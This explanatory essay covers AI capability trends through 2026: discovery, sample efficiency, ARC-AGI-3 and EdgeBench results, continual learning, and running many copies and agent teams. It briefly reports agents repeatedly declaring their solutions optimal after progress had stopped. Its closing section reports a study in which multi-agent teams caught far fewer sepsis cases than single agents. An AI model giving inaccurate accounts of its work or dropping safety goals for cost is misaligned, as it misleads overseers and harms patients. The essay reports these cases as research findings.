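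Don Swanson, an information scientist in Chicago, made a discovery of this kind in 1986. He noticed that one set of papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder of the fingers, to thick blood, and that a separate set reported that fish oil makes blood thinner. Neither set cited the other. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment without doing an experiment, so a system trained on both sets of papers would have had the information to propose it too. A small clinical trial later supported the idea for some patients.

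The economist Tyler Cowen quipped in 2023 that models probably had made such connections and nobody had asked for them. By 2025 he found this less convincing. In the essay *AI Daydreaming*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that people sometimes connect two unrelated memories when their minds wander. A model computes only when someone gives it a task, so it may never connect two facts stored in its weights. Gwern proposes running models in the background on random pairs of ideas and using a second model to pick out the promising results.

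A million facts form about 500 billion pairs. If a model spends 1,000 tokens on each pair at 100 tokens a second, one instance would need about 160,000 years to check them all. Suppose one pair in a billion leads to a real discovery, and the second model passes only one worthless pair in 10,000. The search would then produce 500 discoveries among 50 million false leads. A person avoids most of this work by starting with a problem, as Swanson did, and having a sense of which pairs are worth checking.

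Others think the problem is how models learn. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued in an essay covered by Slashdot in March 2025 that models fill in the gaps between known facts, whereas a breakthrough often starts with a question that goes against what everyone believes. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Models Are Not Ready to Make Scientific Discoveries* draws on a study from Harvard and MIT to compare models to Kepler, who described how planets move, rather than Newton, who explained why. The researchers trained a small model only on planetary orbits. It predicted the paths accurately, but when they used it to work out the forces, it did not recover Newton's law of gravity. This is weak evidence about large models trained on physics textbooks, but it shows that a model can predict accurately without understanding the cause.

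The results of 2026 rule out the strongest form of the puzzle. In May a general-purpose model disproved the 80-year-old geometry conjecture mentioned above, and by late in the year models had settled several more famous open problems in mathematics. Systems that could only restate what people had written would not have done that. The successes fit Gwern's explanation better than Wolf's, since they came once people had models work at length on hard problems, in a subject where a proof-checker can reject millions of false leads with very little computation. But people chose most of those problems, so Wolf's point about asking unexpected questions still stands.

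The answer is less complete for Patel's own example, which was medical. In May 2025 FutureHouse reported that its system Robin had read the literature on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and suggested treating it with ripasudil, a drug that doctors already used for glaucoma. Laboratory tests on cells supported the idea. This is the kind of connection Patel had asked for, but other researchers had earlier proposed drugs of the same class for the disease, and tests on cells do not show whether the drug works in people. A model can suggest many such treatments in an afternoon, but each one still needs a trial in patients that takes years.

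## How much experience they need to learn

Developers train language models on far more text than any person could read, so high scores on tests of knowledge don't show how well a model learns. The usual measure of learning ability is sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gains from a given amount of experience or data. Someone who can ride a bicycle after ten falls has learned more efficiently than someone who needs a hundred, even if they end up riding equally well.

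Language models learn in three ways. They learn from existing text during pretraining, the long first stage, and from attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning. Both change the model's weights. The third way, in-context learning, happens while somebody is using the model. The weights stay fixed, but the output depends on everything in the current input. A user can paste in the rules of an invented card game and play it with the model straight away, but a new conversation starts without the rules.

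A model can answer questions quickly and still learn slowly, because answering and changing the weights are separate processes. Each change in training has to be small, because the same weights encode everything else the model has learned, and a large change to fit one sentence would damage the rest. A fact therefore has to come up many times before the model retains it reliably, as it did in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. Faster chips get through the repetitions sooner but don't reduce the number needed. A person, by contrast, may remember a new colleague's name after hearing it once.

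### Text for a child and text for a model

By early adolescence, a child has heard or read on the order of 100 million words, or about 21,000 a day for 13 years. Alibaba reported that it trained Qwen3, a family of models released in April 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. That is roughly 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times as many as the child has heard or read. A person reading day and night at the average speed for non-fiction would need about 216,000 years to read them all.

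Models can learn grammar from much less text. In the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, researchers train models on about as much text as a human learns from. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) gives the limits as 100 million words in the main track and 10 million in a smaller one. A child who hears 21,000 words a day has heard 10 million by about 16 months of age. Many of the tests use pairs of sentences such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", and a model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. The organisers reported that the winning models of the first round outperformed models trained on trillions of words.

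According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), a masked language model won on language tasks in the 10-million-word track of the 2025 BabyLM round. Such a model learns by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, and the winner changed which words it hid during training. Other strong entries combined the two ways of learning. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for 2026 in English, Dutch and Chinese, after three rounds with English training text only.

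These conditions favor the models. Entrants can go through the text ten times, so a model in the main track may train on a billion words, counting repeats, and there is no limit on computing power. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39% of the text in the first round resembled what children hear or read, and the rest included sources such as Wikipedia. Grammar is also a small part of what a 13-year-old has learned, and none of these small models can hold a conversation as a 13-year-old can. The trillions of extra words used to train larger models seem to improve mainly their knowledge and reasoning.

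### Objections to the comparison

Evolution shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years, so one could say a child is born with a form of pretraining. But the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes (3 billion letters of DNA at two bits each), and only part of it concerns the brain. DeepSeek's model could store about 500 times as much as the whole genome. So evolution can't have supplied many facts, though it may have supplied an excellent method of learning and a readiness to pick up speech. It did not prepare anyone specifically for organic chemistry, which students still learn from a few textbooks.

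Words are also a small part of a child's experience. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher then at Meta, estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, about 50 times the data in the text used to train the largest models of the time. By that count, the child learns less efficiently than the models. But most of what the eyes take in is repetitive, since a room looks nearly the same from one second to the next, and children who are blind from birth still learn to speak fluently. The BabyLM competition has a track for models that learn from pictures as well as text, and in 2024 no entry in it beat the organisers' baseline models. With current methods, at least, adding pictures doesn't make up for having fewer words.

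The breadth of what a model learns accounts for more of the gap, since no child learns law, medicine, programming and dozens of languages all at once. By the earlier storage estimates, a model the size of DeepSeek's could hold about 3,200 times as much as a person retains over a lifetime. If it needs 270,000 times as much text to learn that much, it needs about 85 times as much text per unit of knowledge. This estimate is rough, because people also learn without words and a model may not fill its capacity, but it is far smaller than the original ratio.

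Sample efficiency also matters less for models than for children, because every copy of a model has what one training run learned, while each child has to start from scratch. If a million copies are running, 27 trillion words of training data works out to 27 million words per copy, about a quarter of what one child needs. Training also takes less time. A developer that trains a model on 36 trillion tokens in three months processes about 4.6 million tokens a second across thousands of chips, whereas a child takes 13 years to encounter 100 million words.

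Language models' need for so much data is a handicap in subjects where little exists. There aren't a trillion words to learn from about a company's private methods or a disease with 200 known patients, no matter how many chips the developer owns.

### One grade for a long attempt

Reinforcement learning gets much less information out of each token than pretraining does. In pretraining, every token provides a correction. On a task graded pass or fail, a whole attempt provides a single grade. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, that grade carries on average

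−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. The most it can carry is one bit, when p is one half. When p is 1%, it carries 0.08 bits, because the model nearly always fails and another failure reveals little.

A model that writes 100,000 tokens during a task gets at most one bit from a pass-or-fail grade. If it instead read 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, and each contained two bits it couldn't have predicted, it would get 200,000 bits. Many of those would be useless, such as an author's choice between two synonyms, while the one bit showing that a program works may be exactly what the model needs. Even so, a gap this large means that reinforcement learning needs many attempts.

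Learning from a single grade is harder on long tasks, because the grade doesn't show which of a thousand steps mattered. The common training method makes every step of a successful attempt more likely, including mistakes the model made and later repaired. Long tasks also fail more often. At a success rate of 1%, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no success, and the model learns nothing from them. Developers can run the attempts in parallel, but if each one takes 12 hours, they still wait 12 hours for the grades. Grading parts of a task separately helps, although somebody has to design the grades.

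Companies build practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) treats this effort as evidence that models don't learn as people do. He argues that the work would be wasted if models were about to pick up such skills on the job. His argument overlooks that a skill millions of copies will use may be worth teaching in advance, even to a quick learner.

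### Learning the rules of a new game

Learning within a task can be far more efficient. The clearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games without instructions described above, on which results varied so much with the effort setting. ARC Prize, a foundation started by the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop and the AI researcher François Chollet, made the games. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation said it hoped the games would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn.

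In the games described in the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so players can rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. Of the 135 games, 110 are private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

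Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they saw it. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that each game has been solved by some people. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

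The score for each level is

min(1.15, h ÷ a)²,

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is roughly the median among people who finished the level. If people need 10 actions and the agent takes 20, it scores 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last a third. An agent that finishes only the first three levels, with twice the human number of actions, scores 6/15 of 25%, or 10%. To save money, the testers stop an agent after five times the human median, when finishing the level would earn it no more than 4%.

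When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best of four leading models scored 0.5%. Later that spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that newer models often noticed a real effect, such as a key that rotated an object, and then built a false theory of the game around it. Scores rose very quickly from July.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
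|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | no score |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | no score |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The November scores on the standard setup come from two reviews by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) and *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2's score of 97.7% without naming the setup, but a score so far above 79% presumably came from an adapted setup.

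The adapted setup preserves the model's earlier reasoning as well as its notes. This makes it the fairer comparison with people, because they remember their reasoning from one move to the next. Chollet also accepts this setup, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He objects to software made for the test, but not to general settings that any customer can use.

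In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Models that worked out a game's rules usually needed about as many actions as a person, though ARC Prize had expected them to need more exploration than people even on games they could solve. Astra took notes on objects, positions and rules in a compact code it had invented, which let it plan a sequence of moves before making any.

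The score doesn't count thinking as an action, so a model can partly replace experience with fast thinking, testing ideas in its reasoning that a person might test by pressing keys. That run cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games, while human testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed.

Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how developers could generate huge numbers of tasks resembling an earlier ARC test, and reports that Google's Gemini 3 used that test's numbering of colours although its instructions didn't mention it. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation less useful but doesn't rule it out. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of language models, says the key question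 is how robust the ability is outside such tests.

*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that matching human efficiency doesn't prove that a model formed the same concepts as a person or revised the same guesses. This matters more for a theory of how models reason than for how much experience they need. On small games with fixed rules, the best models of late 2026 need no more experience than people do. But real work rarely has fixed rules or a clear way to win, and ARC Prize doesn't treat the result as proof of human-level general intelligence.

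### Improving over a 12-hour task

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance Seed, the Chinese technology company's AI research group, measures learning on work much closer to a real job. Its 134 tasks include scientific analysis, large software projects, financial and legal documents, formal proofs and computer games. Human experts take an average of 57.2 hours per task, and up to 320, according to the researchers' records and estimates.

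Agents work on each task for at least 12 hours. They can run their own tests as often as they like, and can also submit work to a separate judge, which scores it against hidden criteria and returns feedback. The researchers track the best score so far, out of 100. Averaged over all the tasks, it closely follows

S(t) = S_max ÷ (1 + (t_mid ÷ t)^β),

where t is the time spent, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time the agent takes to reach half of that ceiling and β sets how steeply the curve rises. Progress on single tasks is much less regular, with long plateaus and sudden jumps.

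Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the five models in the main test, scored 39.0 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after 12. It gained 6.7 points between the second hour and the fourth, but only 0.4 in the last two hours.

A rising best score doesn't prove learning, because more attempts also give more chances for a lucky result. To separate learning from luck, the researchers gave Opus 4.8 the same 12 hours on 17 tasks in two ways. One continuous run, in which the agent kept its files and feedback, scored 43.0, while the best of six two-hour runs, each starting from scratch, scored 36.1. The 6.9-point difference comes from experience gained during the task. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 also scored 4.4 points higher after 12 hours with a million tokens of context than with 200,000.

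One agent spent its 12 hours reconstructing the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It raised its best score from 42.8 to 67.0 over 224 submissions, only 27 of which improved that score noticeably. The largest jump came after feedback on the separate parts of its answer showed that one part accounted for most of the error, which a single pass-or-fail grade would not have revealed.

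Newer models learn faster within a task. On 18 tasks where all models started with similar scores, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) gained about eight times as many points in two hours as GPT-5-Codex (September 2025). *EdgeBench* puts the overall trend at a doubling about every three months. Similar starting scores don't guarantee similar background knowledge, so part of the increase may come from better pretraining. The paper has no matching curves for people, so it doesn't show whether an expert would improve faster over the same 12 hours.

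### Learning that lasts after deployment

An agent stores what it learns during a game or a 12-hour run in its context and files, and its weights don't change. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but can't form new ones. Continual learning is the ability to keep acquiring lasting knowledge and skills while in use.

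One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages what a model already knew. In 2026 the AI researcher Stephanie Chan presented experiments on whether in-context learning can reduce it. The idea, as Chan explains it in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, is that a model that uses context to recognise its task could change its weights more selectively. Cost is another obstacle, because providers save money by serving users in batches and would lose much of that saving if every user's copy had entirely different weights.

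Lasting changes would also make models harder to test. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), Chan points out that many methods for evaluating and aligning models assume a fixed model, so a safety test from Monday might not apply to the changed model on Friday.

For now, agents mostly rely on written notes to retain what they learn, and lasting improvements come from the developer. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. A lesson that one copy of Fable 5 learned in a hospital in July could reach the later versions only if Anthropic obtained the data and trained on it.

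Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, is the best-known advocate of the view that this is a basic limit. In a June 2025 essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), he reported spending more than 100 hours building small tools from language models for his own production work. He concluded that companies find it hard to get humanlike labour out of models because the models lack basic abilities, above all continual learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him. In August 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had been more optimistic and said the company had some evidence for his view.

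Patel returned to the subject in August 2026, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. He imagines a saxophone student who plays for the first time, writes down what she learned and hands the notes to another beginner, who does the same for the next, so none of them ever gets to practise. The comparison suits skills that people can't put into words, but it fits less well for a model that already has a lot of relevant training. Replying to an earlier version of the argument in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz suggests that if a model forgets an editor's taste after each session, the editor can start the next one with good examples. A company can also retrain a model on its own records, though that takes more data than one correction from a manager.

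Results on ARC-AGI-3 partly support both sides. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly every game without any change to its weights, but its score fell sharply in the standard setup, where it had to rely on its notes. Notes preserve much of what a model has learned, but they can also lose a good deal of it.

Patel now expects faster progress than he used to. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicts that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. He bases much of this prediction on the view that AI research consists largely of well-defined problems with measurable results, like the mathematics that models had just mastered. A model can solve such a problem in one long session, so it needs lasting memory less.

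Jobs that people learn over years are a harder case. If an employee hears and reads 20,000 words a working day, a model taking in the same words would fill a million-token context in less than eight weeks. After that, it would have to summarise, search its records or discard information. The longest runs in *EdgeBench* lasted 72 hours, which is too short to show how well agents would cope with this limit.

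## How many copies can work at once, and what they add

Every copy of a model starts with everything the model learned in training, so a developer can add AI workers as fast as it can get chips. The developer already has the chips that trained the model, and a short calculation shows how many copies those chips could run.

### Copies from one training run

Let N be the number of weights a model uses for each token and D the number of tokens in its training text. Reading or writing a token takes about 2N operations. Training takes about 6N per token, because working out how to change the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic as the prediction itself. The whole run therefore takes

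6 × N × D

operations. Dividing by 2N gives 3D, the number of tokens the model could write with the same amount of computation. N drops out because a larger model costs more to train and more to run by the same factor.

If a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, it could write 45 trillion with the same amount of computation. An instance writing 100 tokens a second without a break produces about 3.2 billion a year, so that computation would keep about 14,000 instances running for a year. If training took three months, the same chips could run about 57,000 instances at once as soon as it ended. In a year, 14,000 instances running continuously would run for as many hours as about 60,000 office workers work.

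These figures cover only pretraining. A developer that uses as much computation again on reinforcement learning has twice as many chip-hours to reuse, so it can run twice as many copies. Most other corrections lower the number of copies or the amount of work each one does. A reasoning model that writes 9,000 tokens of working for every 1,000-token answer produces a tenth as many answers as a model that replies immediately, though its answers are usually better.

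Agents also read much more than they write. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models their requests as 25 or 128 tokens of input for each token of output. At 25 to one, an agent processes 26 tokens for each one it writes, so the computation that would support 14,000 instances supports only about 550. Providers avoid much of this extra computation by caching what each agent has already read.

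The caches take up memory, which limits how many copies can run at once. Epoch's example is Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion weights, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips with 13,400 gigabytes of memory. The weights take up 500 gigabytes. A copy with 8,000 tokens of context needs about 0.28 gigabytes for its cache, so some 46,000 copies would fit in the remaining memory. With 128,000 tokens of context, each copy needs about 4.5 gigabytes, and only about 2,900 would fit.

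Fewer copies can run at a useful speed. With short contexts, the rack has no spare arithmetic capacity beyond about 870 copies, so adding more only slows down the others. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models this trade-off between each copy's speed and the cost per token.

Epoch AI applied the same method to all the Nvidia chips of this generation sold by the end of 2025, which make up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Together, the chips could write 20 billion tokens a second with short contexts but only 500 million with long ones. At 35 tokens a second per copy, the slowest speed Epoch thought users would accept, they could run 570 million copies of Kimi K2.6 with short contexts or 14 million with long ones.

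### How many workers the copies amount to

Early estimates were far higher than 14,000. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. To get 300 million copies from the formula above, a developer would have to train on about 300 quadrillion tokens, about 20,000 times as many as in the example. Karnofsky's estimate therefore depends on training taking far more computing power, relative to running the model, than it does today.

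Later estimates start from the chips a company uses to serve customers. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day in autumn 2025. At 100 tokens a second, that equals about 2.2 million instances running around the clock. Converting tokens into an equivalent number of human workers is harder, and the result depends heavily on the method.

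| Basis for one human workday | Amount per workday | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| Tokens GPT-5 used on METR's software tasks | 0.8 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Computing power of a human brain | 10^15 operations a second | about 100,000 |

Epoch AI combined the two token-based methods into an estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to 300 million. The METR method is the most informative because it counts the tokens a model used on work that people had also done. It applies only to tasks the model can do, so even the middle estimate doesn't mean that GPT-5 could have replaced 7 million employees.

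World capacity for running models has been growing about 3.4-fold a year. If OpenAI kept its share and each task still took as many tokens, 7 million workers in autumn 2025 would become about 24 million a year later. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the near future of AI, predicts that a leading company will run a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. At the forecast's rate of 500 words a second per copy, they would write about 58 trillion tokens a day, only three times Epoch's estimate for OpenAI in 2025. That many tokens is plausible, but the forecast's assumption that such a capable model would need so little computing power is much bolder.

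### Cheaper copies each year

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a budget that pays for 1,000 copies at some level of ability would pay for 13,000 a year later and 169,000 the year after that. The rate varies widely between tests. Epoch AI has elsewhere given a range of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold for one mathematics test and 3.2-fold for the harder AIME.

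Much of the fall comes from smaller models catching up with the scores of older, larger ones, so it applies to work that models can already do. Someone who needs the best model still has to pay for it. The number of copies of frontier models grows more slowly, and depends on the supply of chips and how well providers use them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Demand for tokens appears to be growing about tenfold a year, so customers may find copies scarce even as the total rises.

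### Copies at work in 2026

Companies usually run far fewer copies per employee than these totals might suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the humans' working time. Jungco's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) explains that this ratio means 24.8 hours of agent running time for each eight-hour human day, equivalent to about three agents working beside each person. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the top 1% of daily users at the company regularly ran more than 60 agent-hours a day by June.

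Running time is a poor measure of output, since an agent that spends six hours on a wrong approach adds as much to total running time as one that spends six hours and succeeds. OpenAI found that over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Its agents also did very little high-level planning. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Both the price and the need for supervision probably limit how many agents each person runs.

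Some projects need much less supervision per agent. The clearest example is the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles originally proved in a paper published in 1995. Formalising the proof means rewriting every step in a language such as Lean so that a program can check the logic, and mathematicians had expected this to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days in August 2026. They proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems and wrote six billion tokens. At 100 tokens a second, one copy would have needed almost two years to write that much, even if it never had to wait.

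The agents' first attempts to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem failed because they lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that kept a shared map of every theorem and the theorems it depended on. An agent could pick an open theorem, prove it and leave the result for others to use. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false statements early. People sometimes suggested priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

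The agents were checking a known argument. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has a five-year grant to do the same job, said we learn nothing about mathematics itself from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The result does show that dozens of copies can finish a huge project quickly if someone can divide it into small parts and check each part automatically. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, had formalised a much longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups, in 24 days. The proof runs to about 15,000 pages, and the agents found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

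A search for new enzymes used many more copies, with a less certain result. Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. The agents worked for a total of about 20,000 hours, roughly what one person would work full-time in ten years.

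Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzyme system does. No program could settle whether this discovery was new or useful, whereas Lean can confirm a proof in a fraction of the time it took to write.

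### Many attempts at the same problem

The simplest way to use many copies is to give them all the same problem. By the pass@k formula given earlier, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is each attempt's chance of success. Suppose p is 10% and an attempt takes 30 minutes. One copy trying repeatedly needs five hours on average to succeed, while 22 copies working in parallel have a 90% chance of producing a correct answer in the first half hour. But if a person needs 15 minutes to check each answer, checking all 22 takes five and a half hours, which cancels most of the time saved.

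An automatic check solves that problem only if it is accurate. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and also a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is then

p ÷ (p + f × (1 − p)).

If 1% of the copies' answers are correct, and a checker accepts all of those and 5% of the wrong ones, only 17% of the accepted answers are correct. This share doesn't depend on the number of copies, so running more of them produces more correct answers and more convincing wrong ones in the same proportion. The proof checker Lean almost never accepts a wrong proof of a correctly stated theorem, so one success among thousands of failures is enough to prove it.

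If there is no way to check the answers, an operator can have the copies vote. If 40% of them reach the right answer and the rest make scattered mistakes, the right answer wins easily. But if 45% make the same mistake, that mistake wins, and adding copies makes this outcome more certain.

### When copies make the same mistakes

Copies of one model differ only in their inputs and in the random choice of tokens, so a misunderstanding in one is likely to occur in the others. Even different models often make the same mistakes. Nikhil Garg of Cornell and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors.

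Statisticians have a simple formula for how much such similarity costs. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of c, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, then the average of k estimates is only as reliable as the average of

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × c)

independent ones. When c is 0.2, a hundred copies are worth 4.8 independent estimates and a thousand are worth 4.98. No number of copies can be worth more than five. A panel of five people with unrelated errors, each as accurate as one copy, would do as well as all of them.

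Copies that behave alike can also do worse as a group, even when each copy's choice is reasonable on its own. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) gave groups of agents and groups of people the same warning about a road. The agents kept avoiding it, so it stayed less crowded and they all spent longer on the alternative. People's reactions varied more. Of 240 human participants, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes per trip, and no agent did. Two other model families showed the same tendency to a lesser degree. The paper attributes the result to the agents' similarity, but the experiment didn't isolate that cause.

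In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to spread their requests over services with limited capacity, and each group could complete at most eight requests. Each agent received a number along with its instructions. In some groups all nine agents had the same number, and in others the numbers differed, but the full set of numbers across all groups was the same in both conditions. With two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini, the agents chose each service about as often in one condition as in the other, but the groups' results differed markedly.

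Varying the copies' choices can recover some of the work lost when they all choose alike. Nine agents choosing independently at random, using the best possible probabilities, would complete 7.4 requests on average without exchanging messages. Giving each copy a different starting point takes almost no effort, but it can't correct a false belief that all of them learned in training.

### When a team beats one agent

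Copies can also divide a job between them. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six tests, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind, a lead agent assigned and reviewed the work. In another, the agents debated as equals, and a third combined both methods. In the simplest kind, agents worked separately and a program joined their results. Every team had the same total computing budget as the single agent. The table shows how much the best and worst kinds of team changed the average score.

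| Test | Work | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | +9.2% | −35% |
| WorkBench | Common office tasks | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Computer tasks using text commands | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in the game Minecraft | −39.1% | −70.0% |

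In financial analysis, one agent could read regulatory filings while others read the news. The work in PlanCraft could not be usefully divided. To make a wall from a stone called diorite, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and made the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. This left the team with less of its budget for making the wall.

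Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to lower the score on tasks where one agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. On WorkBench, however, single agents scored 62.9% and one kind of team still did better. The study also reports that separate agents amplify errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold under a lead agent. These figures measure the extra computation that went into failed coordination. The share of tasks that failed rose only 1.1 to 1.3 times.

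The equal budgets make this a fair test of teamwork, but they leave out the main benefit of copies, which is that an operator can add more to finish sooner. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Stateless Language Agents*, measured that benefit on long programming and optimisation tasks. Fifteen worker agents finished 6.6 to 7.3 times as fast as one. By Amdahl's law, this means that about 8% of the work could not run in parallel, so even unlimited workers would be only 11 to 13 times as fast as one.

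Without clear assignments, the workers also repeated each other's work. In one run with an older system, two agents added the same feature to the same program and got the same score. They then both worked on the next feature, even though one had posted a note claiming it. In another run, progress stopped after 231 million tokens, but the agents went on to use a billion, repeatedly declaring their solutions optimal. Zhang and colleagues had a separate agent assign experiments, which used less than 0.6% of the tokens. With that agent and a fresh, focused context for each worker, their system matched the best rival's final result on one task with 93% fewer tokens.

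Larger teams have more to coordinate. Eight agents that all talk to each other form 28 pairs, and 50 form 1,225. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight. In larger teams, both the total and the number per agent rose. Dozens of agents could work on Fermat's Last Theorem partly because the shared map replaced most conversations.

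### Who takes responsibility

Agents in a team may also neglect problems that each would have dealt with if working alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked for a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 of them. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

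A single agent tended to put safety first, and it caught far more cases than a team of one manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same model. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, and 35 or 36 points lower with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only one to five points lower with two weaker models. The team's programs presumably saved money by treating fewer people, so part of the difference is a choice between goals and not a loss of skill. On another task, the gap between the team and the single agent was smallest with Mythos Preview.

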